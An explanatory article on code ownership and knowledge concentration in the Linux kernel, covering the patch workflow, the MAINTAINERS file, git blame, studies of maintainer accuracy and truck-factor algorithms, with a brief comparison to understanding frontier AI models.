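# Code ownership, maintainer hierarchies and knowledge concentration in the Linux kernel and other large software projects

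## How large programs are written and who answers for each part

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It divides a computer's processor time and memory among other programs and controls hardware such as disks and network cards. Linus Torvalds began writing it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, and it now runs on Android phones and a large share of the world's servers. Its source code, the text that programmers write and other software turns into instructions for the machine, fills more than 80,000 files. Developers group these files into subsystems such as networking, sound and memory management. Most subsystems have a maintainer, who decides which changes enter that part of the kernel and answers for it afterwards.

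On 1 November 2026 the news site Phoronix counted 41,605,120 lines in the kernel's source, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines. Such totals depend on the counting tool. The blog post *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* compares the results of four tools on the same early copy of version 7.2. One tool, which by default skips a type of file describing hardware layouts, gave 40.4 million lines. Two others gave 42.6 million, and a plain count of every line in every file gave 43.2 million.

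Nobody could read all this code and keep up with the changes. Reading 31.4 million lines would take about fifteen years at a thousand lines an hour and forty hours a week, which is a fast pace for anyone trying to understand the code. In the two weeks or so before Phoronix made its count, developers added nearly half a million lines, which would take another twelve weeks to read.

The total overstates how much there is to understand. Most of the growth comes from drivers, which each operate one kind of device, and very little comes from the kernel's core. By sk's count, the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, including huge files of hardware definitions that are mostly generated data. A person could know the kernel's scheduling or memory management very well without having opened any of those files.

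The number of contributors is also at a record. Torvalds released Linux 7.3 on 18 October 2026 with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). The February release, Linux 6.19, had 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers, 333 of them first-time contributors (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). The share of first-time contributors therefore rose from about 16% to 27% in eight months. Vaughan-Nichols attributes the size of the October release to another batch of AMD definitions and a wave of AI-related fixes and clean-ups.

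### From patch to commit

Nearly all of these changes follow the same process. A developer who wants to add a power-saving mode to the driver for a Wi-Fi card, for example, first copies the kernel's repository, which contains all the project's files and a record of past changes. She edits the driver on her own machine. Git, the program that manages the repository, then compares her version with the original and produces a patch, a text that describes a proposed change by showing which lines of code to remove and which to add.

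Above the patch she explains what it does and why, ending with a "Signed-off-by" line that bears her name. By adding this line, she certifies that she wrote the change or otherwise has the right to pass it on. Gerrit's *Signed-off-by* reproduces the kernel's wording of this certification. Maintainers who later hand the patch upwards add lines of their own. Because these lines concern the right to contribute the code, a person can truthfully sign one without understanding the driver well.

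She emails the patch to the mailing list for wireless networking and to the people listed for that driver in a file named MAINTAINERS. Other developers then review the change, question it and ask for corrections. The Linux kernel documentation warns newcomers that few patches leave no room for improvement when first posted. The kernel documentation's *Feature and driver maintainers* requires the driver's maintainer to review every patch that touches only that driver, however trivial. In a fast-moving subsystem such as networking, the maintainer may have two working days to respond. The developer answers the comments and posts a second version, and perhaps several more. According to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, minor fixes can pass quickly, while large or controversial changes can take years.

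Once the wireless maintainer accepts the patch and applies it to a separate copy of the repository, it becomes a commit, a change recorded in the project's history with its author's name, a date and the explanation. Git still lists the developer as the author, even though the maintainer applied her work. The maintainer responsible for networking as a whole then merges the commit along with many others. Before it goes further, the commit also enters linux-next, a trial version of the kernel that combines the subsystems' pending work, where testers can see whether her change conflicts with someone else's.

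Every two or three months Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, in which he pulls the collected commits into the mainline, the main version of the kernel. Only he can do this. For the next six to ten weeks he accepts little except fixes, and then he releases the new version. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the original developer should remain responsible for her code after the release, though other people will adapt it when they change the parts of the kernel it relies on.

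### What git blame shows

The commits that have entered a repository form its commit history, which anyone with a copy of the repository can search. The Git command git blame prints a file and shows beside each line the commit that last modified it and that commit's author. Programmers mostly use the command to find out whom to ask about a puzzling line, while researchers use it to measure authorship. If 300 of the 400 lines in a file carry one developer's name, researchers credit that developer with three quarters of the file.

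`git blame` credits each line to the last person who changed it, so much of the credit for a file can move from the person who wrote it to someone who edited it later. If one programmer writes a 400-line file and a second renames a function that appears on 250 of those lines, the command by default credits the second with 250 lines and the first with 150. The rename may have required no understanding of the file's purpose. The output also omits deleted or replaced lines, according to an older Git manual. Options let the user ignore changes in spacing or trace lines moved from another file, but none can identify a reviewer who persuaded the author to abandon a worse design.

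### Authorship, ownership and knowledge

*Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "authorship" from "ownership", terms that people who write about software often use interchangeably. (FLOSS is free/libre and open source software, whose code anyone may read and change.) Authorship concerns who wrote the code. Ownership is the responsibility for implementing and maintaining it, which a person or an organisation can hold. Knowledge is separate from both and covers the reasons for the design and the details of how the code works, regardless of who has that knowledge.

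Greg Kroah-Hartman's work on the kernel shows how writing code, answering for it and understanding it can fall to different people. He maintains the staging area, a directory for drivers that do not yet meet the kernel's standards. Developers send him each driver with a list of the remaining work and of the people who should receive copies of any patches. He decides what goes in, and drivers that make no progress are eventually removed. He may have written few or none of the lines in any one file there. Git blame would then list the driver's authors and whoever has tidied it since, and a researcher who counted lines would find little or no sign of Kroah-Hartman's involvement, even though he answers for the file. He presumably has a good idea of where the driver falls short of the kernel's standards, while the person who wrote it is more likely to know why the device needs a particular delay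 at start-up.

For small features and drivers, the Linux kernel documentation describes the author as the most natural choice of maintainer, because the author is "intimately familiar with the code". It treats having written none of the code as a red flag in a candidate. Kernel developers therefore take authorship as evidence of knowledge, but they also expect that someone other than the author will eventually maintain the code. An author who lacks the time or interest to look after it must hand it over to another maintainer, and current advice is to have at least two maintainers for any piece of code.

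Reviewing can take up as much of a contributor's work as writing code. Engineers at Bootlin, a company that works on the kernel, contributed 116 commits to version 7.1 and reviewed or merged 137 patches by other people, according to Bootlin's *Linux 7.1 was released*. Counting commits by author would miss those 137 patches. Jakub Kicinski, one of the networking maintainers, publishes a "review score" meant to capture this work. *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) describes it as roughly the number of patches a person has reviewed minus the number that person has posted. Someone who mostly reviews other people's code gets a high score even if few lines are attributed to them in git blame. The score measures activity, so a quick approval can count for as much as a careful reading.

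Studies of large projects have still tended to rely on authorship, because every repository records it and it is easy to count. The usual assumption, as Pilone and colleagues describe it, is that developers know a part of a system in proportion to how often and how much they have contributed to it. Many papers call the main author of a file its "owner". Findings about owners in this literature are therefore often about authors, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they also hold for the people who answer for the code or who understand it.

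### Three views of divided understanding

The kernel's leaders believe that delegation works, as do advocates of modular design, the practice of splitting a program into parts that people can change without knowing how the other parts work. In their view, nobody needs to understand the whole program as long as someone competent answers for each part and the parts fit together. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the project long ago grew too large for one developer to inspect every patch. Torvalds generally trusts the subsystem maintainers to send him good ones.

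Researchers who estimate the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble, think a few people hold most of the knowledge, and they point to how unevenly the writing of code is divided. Pilone and colleagues used git blame on 80 large open-source projects, including Linux, and found that one person had written at least half of the current lines in 87% of the files they analysed.

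Critics of these metrics object that authorship records do not show who understands the code. A reviewer may know a file well without having written any of it, and an author may have forgotten it, or never have understood it if their change was mechanical. Pilone and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They present their figures as a measure of concentrated authorship and note that such figures leave out code review and project management.

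Similar questions arise about frontier models, the most capable AI models. Programmers write the software that trains such a model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. None of those numbers has an author recorded in a commit history, and no maintainer answers for part of the model as Kicinski answers for the kernel's networking code. Some researchers want to make up for this by studying the finished model. The most ambitious proposal, enumerative safety, is to list everything the model represents internally and check that none of it is dangerous. But people trust Linux even though nobody understands all of it, which is a reason to ask whether safety requires anyone to understand all of a frontier model.

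## The case for delegation and how the Linux kernel divides responsibility

The case for delegation starts with how designers divide up a program. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two designs for a small program that produces an index. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line so that each of its words comes first in turn, and sorts the results alphabetically. The obvious design has a module for each step. All these modules depend on how the text is stored in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to revise nearly every one. Parnas preferred a design in which a single module stores the text. The other modules call it to get a given character of a given word, so they still work when the format changes.

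Parnas called this information hiding. Designers begin by listing the decisions that are hard to make or likely to change, and they assign each decision to one module. Other modules can use that module only through an interface, a fixed set of requests, so their programmers need not know how it meets those requests. Parnas described a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of a program. He expected that separate groups could write modules with little communication, and that a newcomer could study the system one module at a time.

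Each Linux file system generally has its own way of laying out files on a disk, but an application opens a file with the same request on all of them. In *Kernel Modules*, part of the 1999 essay *The Linux Edge*, Torvalds explained that open-source development needs this kind of separation because people who change the same code in parallel get in each other's way. He wrote that "managing people and managing code led to the same design decision". Without the separation, he would have had to check every changed file for effects on everything else. It also let him accept a new file system from someone whose patches he did not entirely trust, since a fault in it would affect only the people using it.

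The separation is weaker in the kernel than in Parnas's example. All the kernel's code shares the same memory, so a bug in a file system that is in use can crash the whole machine. The kernel's internal interfaces also change between releases. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a patch that changes how a core function is called conflicts with every pending patch that calls it the old way. Whoever makes such a change is generally expected to fix the code that relied on the old interface. A driver's maintainer can therefore ignore much of the work on the core, but core developers have to take the drivers into account.

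Torvalds puts less weight on modularity than Parnas did. In *Re: Linux 2.6.25-rc8*, an email to the kernel's main mailing list, Torvalds (2008) called modularity important but secondary. The primary issue was "just the interpersonal trust people build up over time". He thought developers are so used to seeing one person look after one piece of code that they sometimes come to think the trust belongs to the subsystem rather than to the person. According to WP Tavern's *Linus Torvalds Shares Lessons from 25 Years of Open Source Project Maintainership*, he also said trust stays with a person who changes employer. Newcomers earn it by sending many small patches until the maintainers know what to expect from them.

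Good modular interfaces reduce how much anyone has to understand, but trust lets one person act on another's understanding without sharing it. Torvalds needs that trust because he merges much code that he has not read. eWeek's *Torvalds Says Open Source Is the Way to Combat Software Complexity* reports that he claimed to know the big picture of every area of the kernel and said he could tell a right patch from a wrong one. But he now leaves the particular areas to maintainers, and he expected Linux to continue without him if a bus hit him. In MacSurfer's *Even Linus Torvalds doesn't completely understand the Linux kernel*, he describes the workflow as "way more important than the code", because developers with a good workflow know how to deal with a bug when one appears. His case for delegation therefore allows for mistakes, which he relies on people to find and fix.

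### An entry in the MAINTAINERS file

Developers use the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file to find out where to send a patch. The file, headed *List of maintainers*, has an entry for each area of the code, and each line of an entry starts with a letter that shows what kind of information follows. A typical entry is the one for 9P, a protocol for using files stored on another machine. People often use 9P today to give a virtual machine access to folders on the computer that runs it.

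| Line | In the 9P entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| M | Eric Van Hensbergen, Latchesar Ionkov, Dominique Martinet | Maintainers, to whom developers send patches |
| R | Christian Schoenebeck | A reviewer, who should get a copy |
| L | The v9fs mailing list | Public discussion of patches |
| S | Maintained | Whether anyone looks after the code |
| W | A project page on GitHub | Information about the project |
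| Q | A page on Patchwork, a website that tracks emailed patches | The queue of patches |
| T | Two Git repositories, apparently Van Hensbergen's and Martinet's | Where the maintainers collect changes |
| F | Six patterns, including `fs/9p/` and `net/9p/` | The files that the entry covers |

The status on the S line can take five main values. "Maintained" means someone looks after the code, and "Supported" means someone is paid to do so. "Odd Fixes" marks code whose maintainer has little time for it. "Orphan" marks code with no maintainer, and "Obsolete" generally marks code that developers have replaced with something newer.

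The six patterns on the F lines match files in four of the kernel's top-level directories: documentation, file systems, networking and shared header files. A subsystem therefore groups files by subject and need not match a single directory. Entries also overlap. The file that documents 9P falls under both the 9P entry and the entry for documentation as a whole.

Some entries fit the format badly. The entry for the AD1889, an old sound driver, has the status "Maintained" but lists only a mailing list and a web page, with no person. The entry for address space layout randomisation, a security technique that places programs at unpredictable positions in memory, names a maintainer but no files. A few M lines still hold a company's group address, although the Linux kernel documentation now requires maintainers to be human because "one cannot build trust with a mailing list". There are also more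 entries than people. Michael Hennerich, for example, is listed as a maintainer in at least thirteen entries for devices made by Analog Devices.

Most developers run `get_maintainer.pl`, a script in the kernel's repository, on their patch instead of searching the file by hand. The script finds which files the patch changes, looks for entries whose patterns match those files, and prints the people and mailing lists that should receive the patch. Besides the F lines, an entry can have X lines that exclude files and N lines that match part of a path anywhere in the kernel. One N line matches every file with "tegra", the name of a family of Nvidia chips, in its path. K lines match text inside a patch, so a maintainer can receive any patch that mentions a particular function.

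When a file matches an F pattern, the script by default ignores Git's record of who has worked on it. When a file matches an N pattern, the script also adds people who have signed commits to it. From the start, developers argued about whether to rely on Git's record. In 2007 Joe Perches, who was tired of looking up addresses, proposed the script and sent 556 patches to add the file patterns it needed. Many recipients complained about the volume of email, according to Webster (2007), in *Linux: Determining Maintainers*, and others argued that Git would be a better source for the information. Commit history stays up to date without any effort, but it only shows who has changed a file, and someone who once fixed a bug there has not agreed to be responsible for it.

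Until 2025 the script showed a status other than "Maintained" by changing the description beside a maintainer's name, which did not work for entries that listed nobody. Babka (2025) changed the script to report the status separately, so that developers could see whether a subsystem was well maintained or lacked maintainers before waiting for an answer.

### From the mailing list to Torvalds

A patch from February 2026 shows how people put their names to a change to the kernel. Stephen Rothwell had maintained linux-next, the trial version of the kernel, for many years and was handing it over to Mark Brown. *linux-next: update maintainer info* (Dunlap, 2026) removed Rothwell from the MAINTAINERS entry and put Brown's name into the documentation. Randy Dunlap ended the patch with his Signed-off-by line and copied both men and the people responsible for the documentation. Rothwell and Brown each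 replied with an Acked-by line. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, then applied the patch.

*The List is the Process* (2019), a study of how to match emailed patches with the commits they become, describes what these lines mean. A reviewer who wants a patch to go in replies with Acked-by, and anyone who has tested it successfully can reply with Tested-by. The maintainer copies these lines into the commit message, alongside the chain of Signed-off-by lines. A later developer can read that chain from top to bottom to see who wrote the change and who handled it. The chain does not reach Torvalds, because a maintainer who pulls a batch of finished commits leaves them unchanged. Git records the transfer in a separate merge commit.

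The final commit can hide how patches changed after they were submitted. *The List is the Process* gives an example from BusyBox, a collection of small command-line programs whose developers also send patches to a mailing list. Tias Guns sent two patches, and the maintainer, Denys Vlasenko, changed them heavily, combined them into one commit and rewrote the message. In the kernel, two maintainers sometimes apply the same patch to their own repositories, so it appears twice in the history.

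Most subsystem maintainers run their own "tree", a version of the kernel's repository in which they collect patches for the next release. According to the Linux kernel's guide to submitting patches, they want developers to prepare patches against that tree, and the T line shows where to find it. Some trees feed into others, as the wireless tree feeds into the networking tree. The Linux kernel documentation calls this a "chain of trust", because each maintainer trusts the people who manage the trees that feed into their own. The chain rarely has more than two or three links. Patches that belong to no obvious tree usually go to Andrew Morton, whose own tree supplies about 5 to 10% of the changes in a typical release.

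When the merge window opens, the top-level maintainers each email Torvalds a pull request, asking him to merge the changes they have collected. The mainline can then take in close to 1,000 changes a day. If Torvalds spent ten hours a day reviewing them, he would have about 36 seconds for each. He looks closely at some requests and much less closely at others. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he had picked only 112 himself, or just over 1%.

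Maintainers near the bottom of the chain therefore have to read most patches the most closely, because they know the driver or file system and decide whether to apply the changes. People further up can check that the trees fit together and that the combined kernel works, but they have little time to reconsider each change. If the first maintainer misses a subtle error, the next person to notice it may well be a user. Because some errors get through, developers concentrate between the merge window and the release on regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work, and they often revert patches that cause them. Most releases still go out with a handful of known regressions.

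### How accurate the MAINTAINERS file is

This system depends on the file being right, since a wrong entry can send a patch to someone who will never answer. *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (Corbet, 2021) checked the entries against the commit history, an idea that came from Jakub Kicinski, the networking maintainer. Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote a script that found when each entry's listed maintainers had last worked on the files that entry covered. The script counted writing, handling or reviewing a patch as work if the person had left a Signed-off-by, Reviewed-by or Acked-by line.

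Of the file's 2,280 entries, 367 (about 16%) either had no maintainer or listed one who had never appeared in the Git history. Most of these gaps mattered little. Many of the entries covered old hardware, such as floppy drives on Arm computers, for which nobody was sending patches. Corbet thought much of this code could probably be removed. A few entries covered no files at all, including one for "embedded Linux", which listed three maintainers.

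To find gaps that might matter, Corbet then looked for entries whose maintainers were missing or had been inactive for at least six months, but whose files had received at least 50 commits in about a year. He found thirty. Two covered too many files and were credited with other people's work. Three listed a company's address, which never appears as the author of a commit, but the company's engineers were working on at least one of these. In eight, the listed maintainer had stopped but someone else, often a colleague, had taken over without updating the file. The remaining seventeen, less than 1% of all entries, seemed to have no maintainer.

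The count of seventeen was still slightly too high. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, who works on the kernel's media code, recognised one of them as a camera driver that was actively maintained. The script had missed its maintainer because he signed his commits with a variant of his listed email address. Another maintainer wrote that the script had probably missed him for a similar reason. Chehab also pointed out that a working driver may need no changes for years, so a maintainer's silence does not prove that the driver is neglected.

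But the script could also make the file look better than it was. An entry that covers a whole directory makes someone responsible for files they may never open. Corbet, for example, was listed for all of the kernel's documentation but said he "certainly cannot be said to be 'maintaining' many of those files". A search for active maintainers would miss this problem because he was active somewhere in the directory.

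About 2,800 files had no entry. Most were header files, which declare functions and data for other files to use, and Corbet thought that most of these probably did have a maintainer whose entry didn't list them. He thought the same of 72 uncovered files in the directory that holds much of the kernel's core. He concluded that most subsystems had maintainers who were at least trying to take care of their code, and that "the situation could be a lot worse".

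Developers do maintain the `MAINTAINERS` file. *Related work to MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (Bulwahn, 2021) describes several months spent following up errors that `get_maintainer.pl` reports when it checks the file. Lukas Bulwahn had also tried to assign by hand the header files that no entry covered. He concluded that a script would have to propose the assignments and experts would have to check them. An attempt to split the file into smaller ones, which might have been easier to keep current, failed in 2017 because Torvalds did not like it.

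*Number of Orphaned Linux Kernel Modules Doubles in 2 Years*, by the blogger Lunduke, gives a more recent but cruder count. Entries with the status "Orphan" rose from 75 in August 2023 to 138 in August 2025, when roughly 2,496 were listed with an active maintainer. Lunduke counted only what the file lists, whereas Corbet compared the file with people's work, so Lunduke's figures do not show whether the listed maintainers were really active. The number of orphans also rises when someone corrects the entry of a maintainer who stopped working years ago, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more code is neglected. The Linux kernel documentation encourages such corrections because developers waste effort consulting people who no longer answer. In spring 2026, for instance, according to the kernel log, a developer marked the driver for PPP over Ethernet, a method of connecting to an internet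 provider, as an orphan.

### Whether patches take the listed route

Even a complete and current MAINTAINERS file could be a poor guide to how the kernel works if maintainers ignored it. Pia Eichinger examined this in her bachelor's thesis, *So you're a Linux kernel developer?* (2021). Her stated aims were to assess the kernel's development process and to support the use of Linux where failures can be dangerous. Companies that want to put Linux in a car or a medical device may have to show that its developers follow a defined process. Nobody had written down the kernel's whole process, so she tried to reconstruct it from the MAINTAINERS file and the development history.

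Eichinger's first problem was that the file does not show what counts as a subsystem. *Finding real-world kernel subsystems* (Corbet, 2021) reports that more than 100 entries had "media" somewhere in their names, but none was simply the media subsystem. She therefore treated each entry as a point on a graph and connected two points if their entries covered some of the same code. The full graph was too tangled to read, so she kept only the largest 20% of the entries. Groups of connected points then stood out, and she took these to be the real subsystems.

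She found twelve large groups: the Arm architecture, code for a family of Arm chips called OMAP, drivers, cryptography, USB, graphics, networking, media, documentation, sound, SCSI storage and InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres. In the media group, one entry for shared infrastructure connected many entries for individual drivers, as it should in a hierarchy. The graphics group consisted of many small, overlapping clusters. Corbet thought this probably reflected the way a group of graphics maintainers shares the job of applying patches.

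The twelve groups leave out parts of the kernel, including memory management and process scheduling, and one reader of Corbet's article asked where the processor architectures other than Arm were. Eichinger kept only the largest entries, which favoured areas that cover a lot of code, but some of the most important parts of the kernel are small. Another reader suggested also grouping entries that share a Git repository, which would have made the graphics developers' cooperation easier to see. Kernel developers have not settled how to group the entries either. In May 2026 Chehab proposed turning the web version of the MAINTAINERS file into a table that readers could filter, with the entries sorted by subsystem. Dunlap (2026), in *Re: Improve process/maintainers output*, replied by asking how the software would determine the subsystem and whether it just used the heading.

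Eichinger also compared the maintainers who applied patches with those listed for the patched files in the kernel's MAINTAINERS file. Bulwahn quotes her conclusion that around 20% of patches were "theoretically wrongly integrated" on a strict reading of MAINTAINERS. She added that the real structure was more complicated than it appears in that file.

Two commits in *Maintainers Survey*, the website of a follow-up project, show how complicated it can be to judge whether the right maintainer applied a patch. The researchers ran `get_maintainer.pl` as it stood when the author sent the final version of a patch, and checked whether the person who applied the patch was among the listed maintainers. In the first case, Swati Sharma wrote a patch to shared graphics code that reads the data a monitor provides about itself, and Jani Nikula applied it. Nikula was listed for Intel's graphics drivers but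 not for the shared code, so the check classed the route as irregular. The route was probably fine, given how graphics maintainers share their work.

The second case is harder to judge. Tetsuo Handa, who maintained a security module called TOMOYO, wrote and applied a patch to lockdep, a tool that finds mistakes in how kernel code locks shared data. The file did not list him as a maintainer of lockdep. He may have had the agreement of the people who were listed, or the patch may have missed the review that the file is meant to ensure. The researchers were asking maintainers about such cases because they could not tell from the history whether the route was reasonable.

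Other irregular routes follow accepted custom. The kernel documentation's *Documentation subsystem maintainer entry profile* describes that subsystem's boundaries as "rather fuzzier than normal" and says that many other maintainers freely apply changes there when it is convenient. A networking maintainer who corrects a page about networking would then count as breaking the rule in the file while following the documented custom. The 20% is therefore better read as a measure of how far practice departs from the file than as an error rate.

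That distance seems to have shrunk. *Maintainers Survey* reports that the share of patches integrated through the regular route rose from about 65% in 2011 to about 90% in 2022. The researchers call their analysis early-stage and give only these two rounded figures. They take the rise to show that the project can keep growing and that organised processes have become more important to it.

If the figures hold, maintainers may have become more careful to send patches by the listed route, or they may have corrected the file to match what they were already doing. Either change would make the file more useful to a developer with a patch, but only the first would change how the code is reviewed. It is also uncertain whether following the process leads to good software. Eichinger's project assumed that following a sensible process more closely leads to better code, but a reader of Corbet's article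 objected that strictly following a bad process would produce bad code just as reliably.

### Responsibility and understanding

Delegation assigns responsibility effectively in the kernel, even though the project has no central employer. Most code has an active, listed maintainer, and most patches pass through one. The Linux kernel documentation describes the project as "an anarchy held together by (rarely expressed) mutual respect, trust and convenience", and it compares being a maintainer to taking a turn on call rather than holding power.

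A maintainer listing doesn't reliably show who understands the code, because it can change while nobody's knowledge does. In October 2024 a patch removed several maintainers from the file for legal compliance. Kexy Biscuit (2024) protested that nobody had reviewed the change on the mailing list, not even the people it removed. Whatever the merits of the decision, those people still knew their drivers as well as before. Conversely, Wolfram Sang looked after a large set of drivers for I2C, a simple connection between chips, while their entry listed no active maintainer.

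Supporters of delegation can reply that people become maintainers by showing that they know the code. According to Torvalds, newcomers earn trust over a long period by sending patch after patch while maintainers see how each one turns out. The documentation also warns against choosing managers, or anyone unknown to the community, as maintainers. Because of these customs, maintainers probably know a good deal about their code, at least when they start.

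But a good record mostly shows that a person's changes have not caused visible trouble. Someone can build such a record with small fixes and still be unable to explain why the code is designed as it is. Understanding can also fade while a maintainer remains listed in the MAINTAINERS file, which does not record how well a person knows the code. A maintainer who once knew every file may now have time only to skim the patches. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a survey of research on how developers find and fix kernel bugs, concludes that maintainers' capacity does not grow with the number of patches and bug reports they receive.

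## The case that a few developers hold most of the knowledge

A project may still depend on a handful of people even when every part of the program has a maintainer. Programmers worried about this long before anyone tried to measure it. In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list for the Python programming language to imagine that Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just been to a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes Python at that time as having a truck factor of one.

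An earlier method of calculating truck factors counted everyone who had edited a file as knowing it, and was too slow for projects with more than about thirty developers. Avelino and colleagues proposed a method that gives more weight to larger contributions and can handle a project the size of Linux. It first determines who counts as an author of each file, then estimates how many of these authors would have to leave before more than half of the files had no author left.

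### Who counts as an author of a file

The method begins with a list of the project's source files, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from other projects. It treats two contributors as one person if they share an email address or if their names differ by a single character. It then goes through the commit history and gives everyone who has changed a file a degree of authorship (DOA) for that file:

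DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA, for "first authorship", is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL, for "deliveries", is the number of changes the developer has made to the file since then. AC, for "acceptances", is the number of changes other people have made to it. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the hundredth change by someone else lowers the score far less than the first.

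Thomas Fritz and colleagues devised the score. *What is the Truck Factor of Popular GitHub Applications?* (Avelino, Valente and Hora, 2015), an early version of the truck-factor study, reports that they derived its weights from an experiment with seven professional Java programmers. Under these weights, creating a file counts nearly as much as seven later changes.

Suppose Ana creates a file and then changes it 5 times, Ben changes it 10 times, and Cy changes it once. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.820 − 0.798, or about 4.41.

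| Developer | FA | DL | AC | Score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4.41 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4.31 | 0.98 |
| Cy | 0 | 1 | 15 | 2.57 | 0.58 |

A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is more than 0.75 times the highest score for that file and at least 3.293, the constant at the start of the formula. Ana and Ben meet both conditions and Cy meets neither, so the file has two authors.

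The second threshold mainly affects people who did not create the file. Such a person needs 5 changes to reach 3.293 if others have changed the file 10 times, and 10 changes if others have changed it 100 times. A creator can also lose authorship. If Ana never returned to her file and Ben made all the later changes, she would stop counting as an author at his tenth change. If each later change came from a different person, she would remain an author until the thirtieth change. The dates of the changes don't matter, so work from ten years ago counts as much as work from last week.

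Avelino and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting 120 files from six popular projects, including Linux, and comparing the scores with the output of git blame. With these thresholds, 64% of the authors they identified had more lines in git blame than anyone else, and 91% were among the top three. This agreement is reassuring about the calculation, but it cannot show that either measure identifies the people who understand the file, because both use the same commit history. The researchers therefore also surveyed developers.

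### Removing authors one at a time

After assigning authors to files, the algorithm checks whether at least half of the files have an author. If they do, it removes the person who authors the most files, adds one to the truck factor and checks again. It stops when fewer than half of the files have an author left.

Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Cy of files 9 and 10. The algorithm removes Ana first because she has the most files. Files 1 to 4 now have no author, but the other 60% of the files still do. The algorithm then removes Ben. Only Cy's two files, or 20%, still have an author, so the algorithm stops with a truck factor of 2.

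The 50% limit reflects an assumption by Avelino and colleagues that a project whose authors cover less than half of its files will face serious delays or probably end. If the limit were 70%, Ana's departure alone would take coverage below it, so the same project would have a truck factor of 1.

The algorithm can also miss a smaller group of people whose departure would do the same damage. Suppose Dana is an author of files 1 to 4, but each of those files has a second author. Gus alone authors files 5 to 7, and Hal alone authors files 8 to 10. Losing Gus and Hal would leave only 40% of the files with an author, so the true minimum is 2. But the algorithm removes Dana first because she has the most files, and every file still has an author after she is gone. It then has to remove Gus and Hal as well, so it reports 3. Checking every group would avoid the error but would take far too long in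 a project with thousands of authors.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 in 45 projects and 2 in another 42, so 65% scored 2 or below. Only about a quarter scored above 4. Their research group, ASERG, lists the result for each project. The web framework Flask and the charting library D3 scored 1, the data-analysis library pandas scored 2, WordPress scored 5, and the programming language PHP scored 18. Linux had the highest score, 57.

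A project could have many contributors and still have a low truck factor. Backbone, a library for building web applications, had 248 developers, but only six counted as authors of any file, and its truck factor was 2. In Sprockets, which prepares files for websites, two people had made 95% of the commits, while 27 of the 61 developers had each made a single commit that changed one line.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) got similar results in a larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They applied the same algorithm to 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of 1 in 57% of them and 2 in another 25%. Fewer than 6% scored above 5, and the highest score was 26. In 16% of the projects, all the truck factor developers had left at some point, though some of those projects found new ones.

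Researchers still use the algorithm, sometimes with a different measure of expertise. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), which examines how AI-written code affects estimates of this kind, keeps the step-by-step removal of authors but replaces the degree of authorship with a newer measure.

### Why the same project has several truck factors

The result depends heavily on which files researchers count. The clearest case is Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Mac computers. In 2015 its repository held thousands of recipes, each containing instructions for installing one package. People who developed or used a package typically wrote its recipe, and Homebrew's core developers rarely did. When Avelino and colleagues included the recipes, the algorithm had to remove 250 authors before more than half of the files had no author left, but it had to remove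 only two when they excluded the recipes.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the two main authors left, hundreds of people would still know their own recipes, but more than half of the files in the program that runs those recipes would have no author left. The figure of two therefore matters more to users who need Homebrew to keep working.

Drivers have a similar effect on the figure for Linux. Many people write one driver and little else, so counting drivers spreads authorship over a large number of people. The published values come from successive versions of the same study:

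| Version | Linux, all source files | Linux without drivers | Homebrew, all source files | Homebrew without recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | 90 | not given | 159 | 1 |
| September 2015 | 130 | 57 | 250 | 2 |
| 2016 | not given | 57 | 250 | 2 |

The often-quoted 90 and 57 therefore differ mainly because only the first includes drivers. The calculation also changed between versions, and in the September revision Avelino and colleagues raised the figure for all of Linux's source files from 90 to 130 without explaining why. They warned that large collections of plug-ins, such as drivers, lead to overestimates. They left drivers out of the 2016 study because the rest of the kernel does not depend on them. But a computer needs drivers for its own disk and network card, so someone who relies on particular hardware would also want to know about those files.

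The algorithm also gives equal weight to every file it includes, so a file that controls which program runs next counts no more than one that converts temperatures for a rarely used sensor. Avelino and colleagues corrected for this only in the extreme cases, by leaving out recipes and drivers. They noted that an outsider would struggle to separate the core from the rest in other projects.

### How authorship is divided in the kernel

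A truck factor of 57 gives little information about the thousands of other people who work on Linux. *Measuring and Analyzing Code Authorship in 1+118 Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2019) used the degree of authorship to study 66 releases of the kernel, from version 2.6.12 in June 2005 to version 4.17 in June 2018. The study left out about 9% of the source files in the last release because the history didn't show who had created them. Before the kernel moved to Git, Torvalds had often imported a whole release as a single commit, which made him look like the author of all the work in it.

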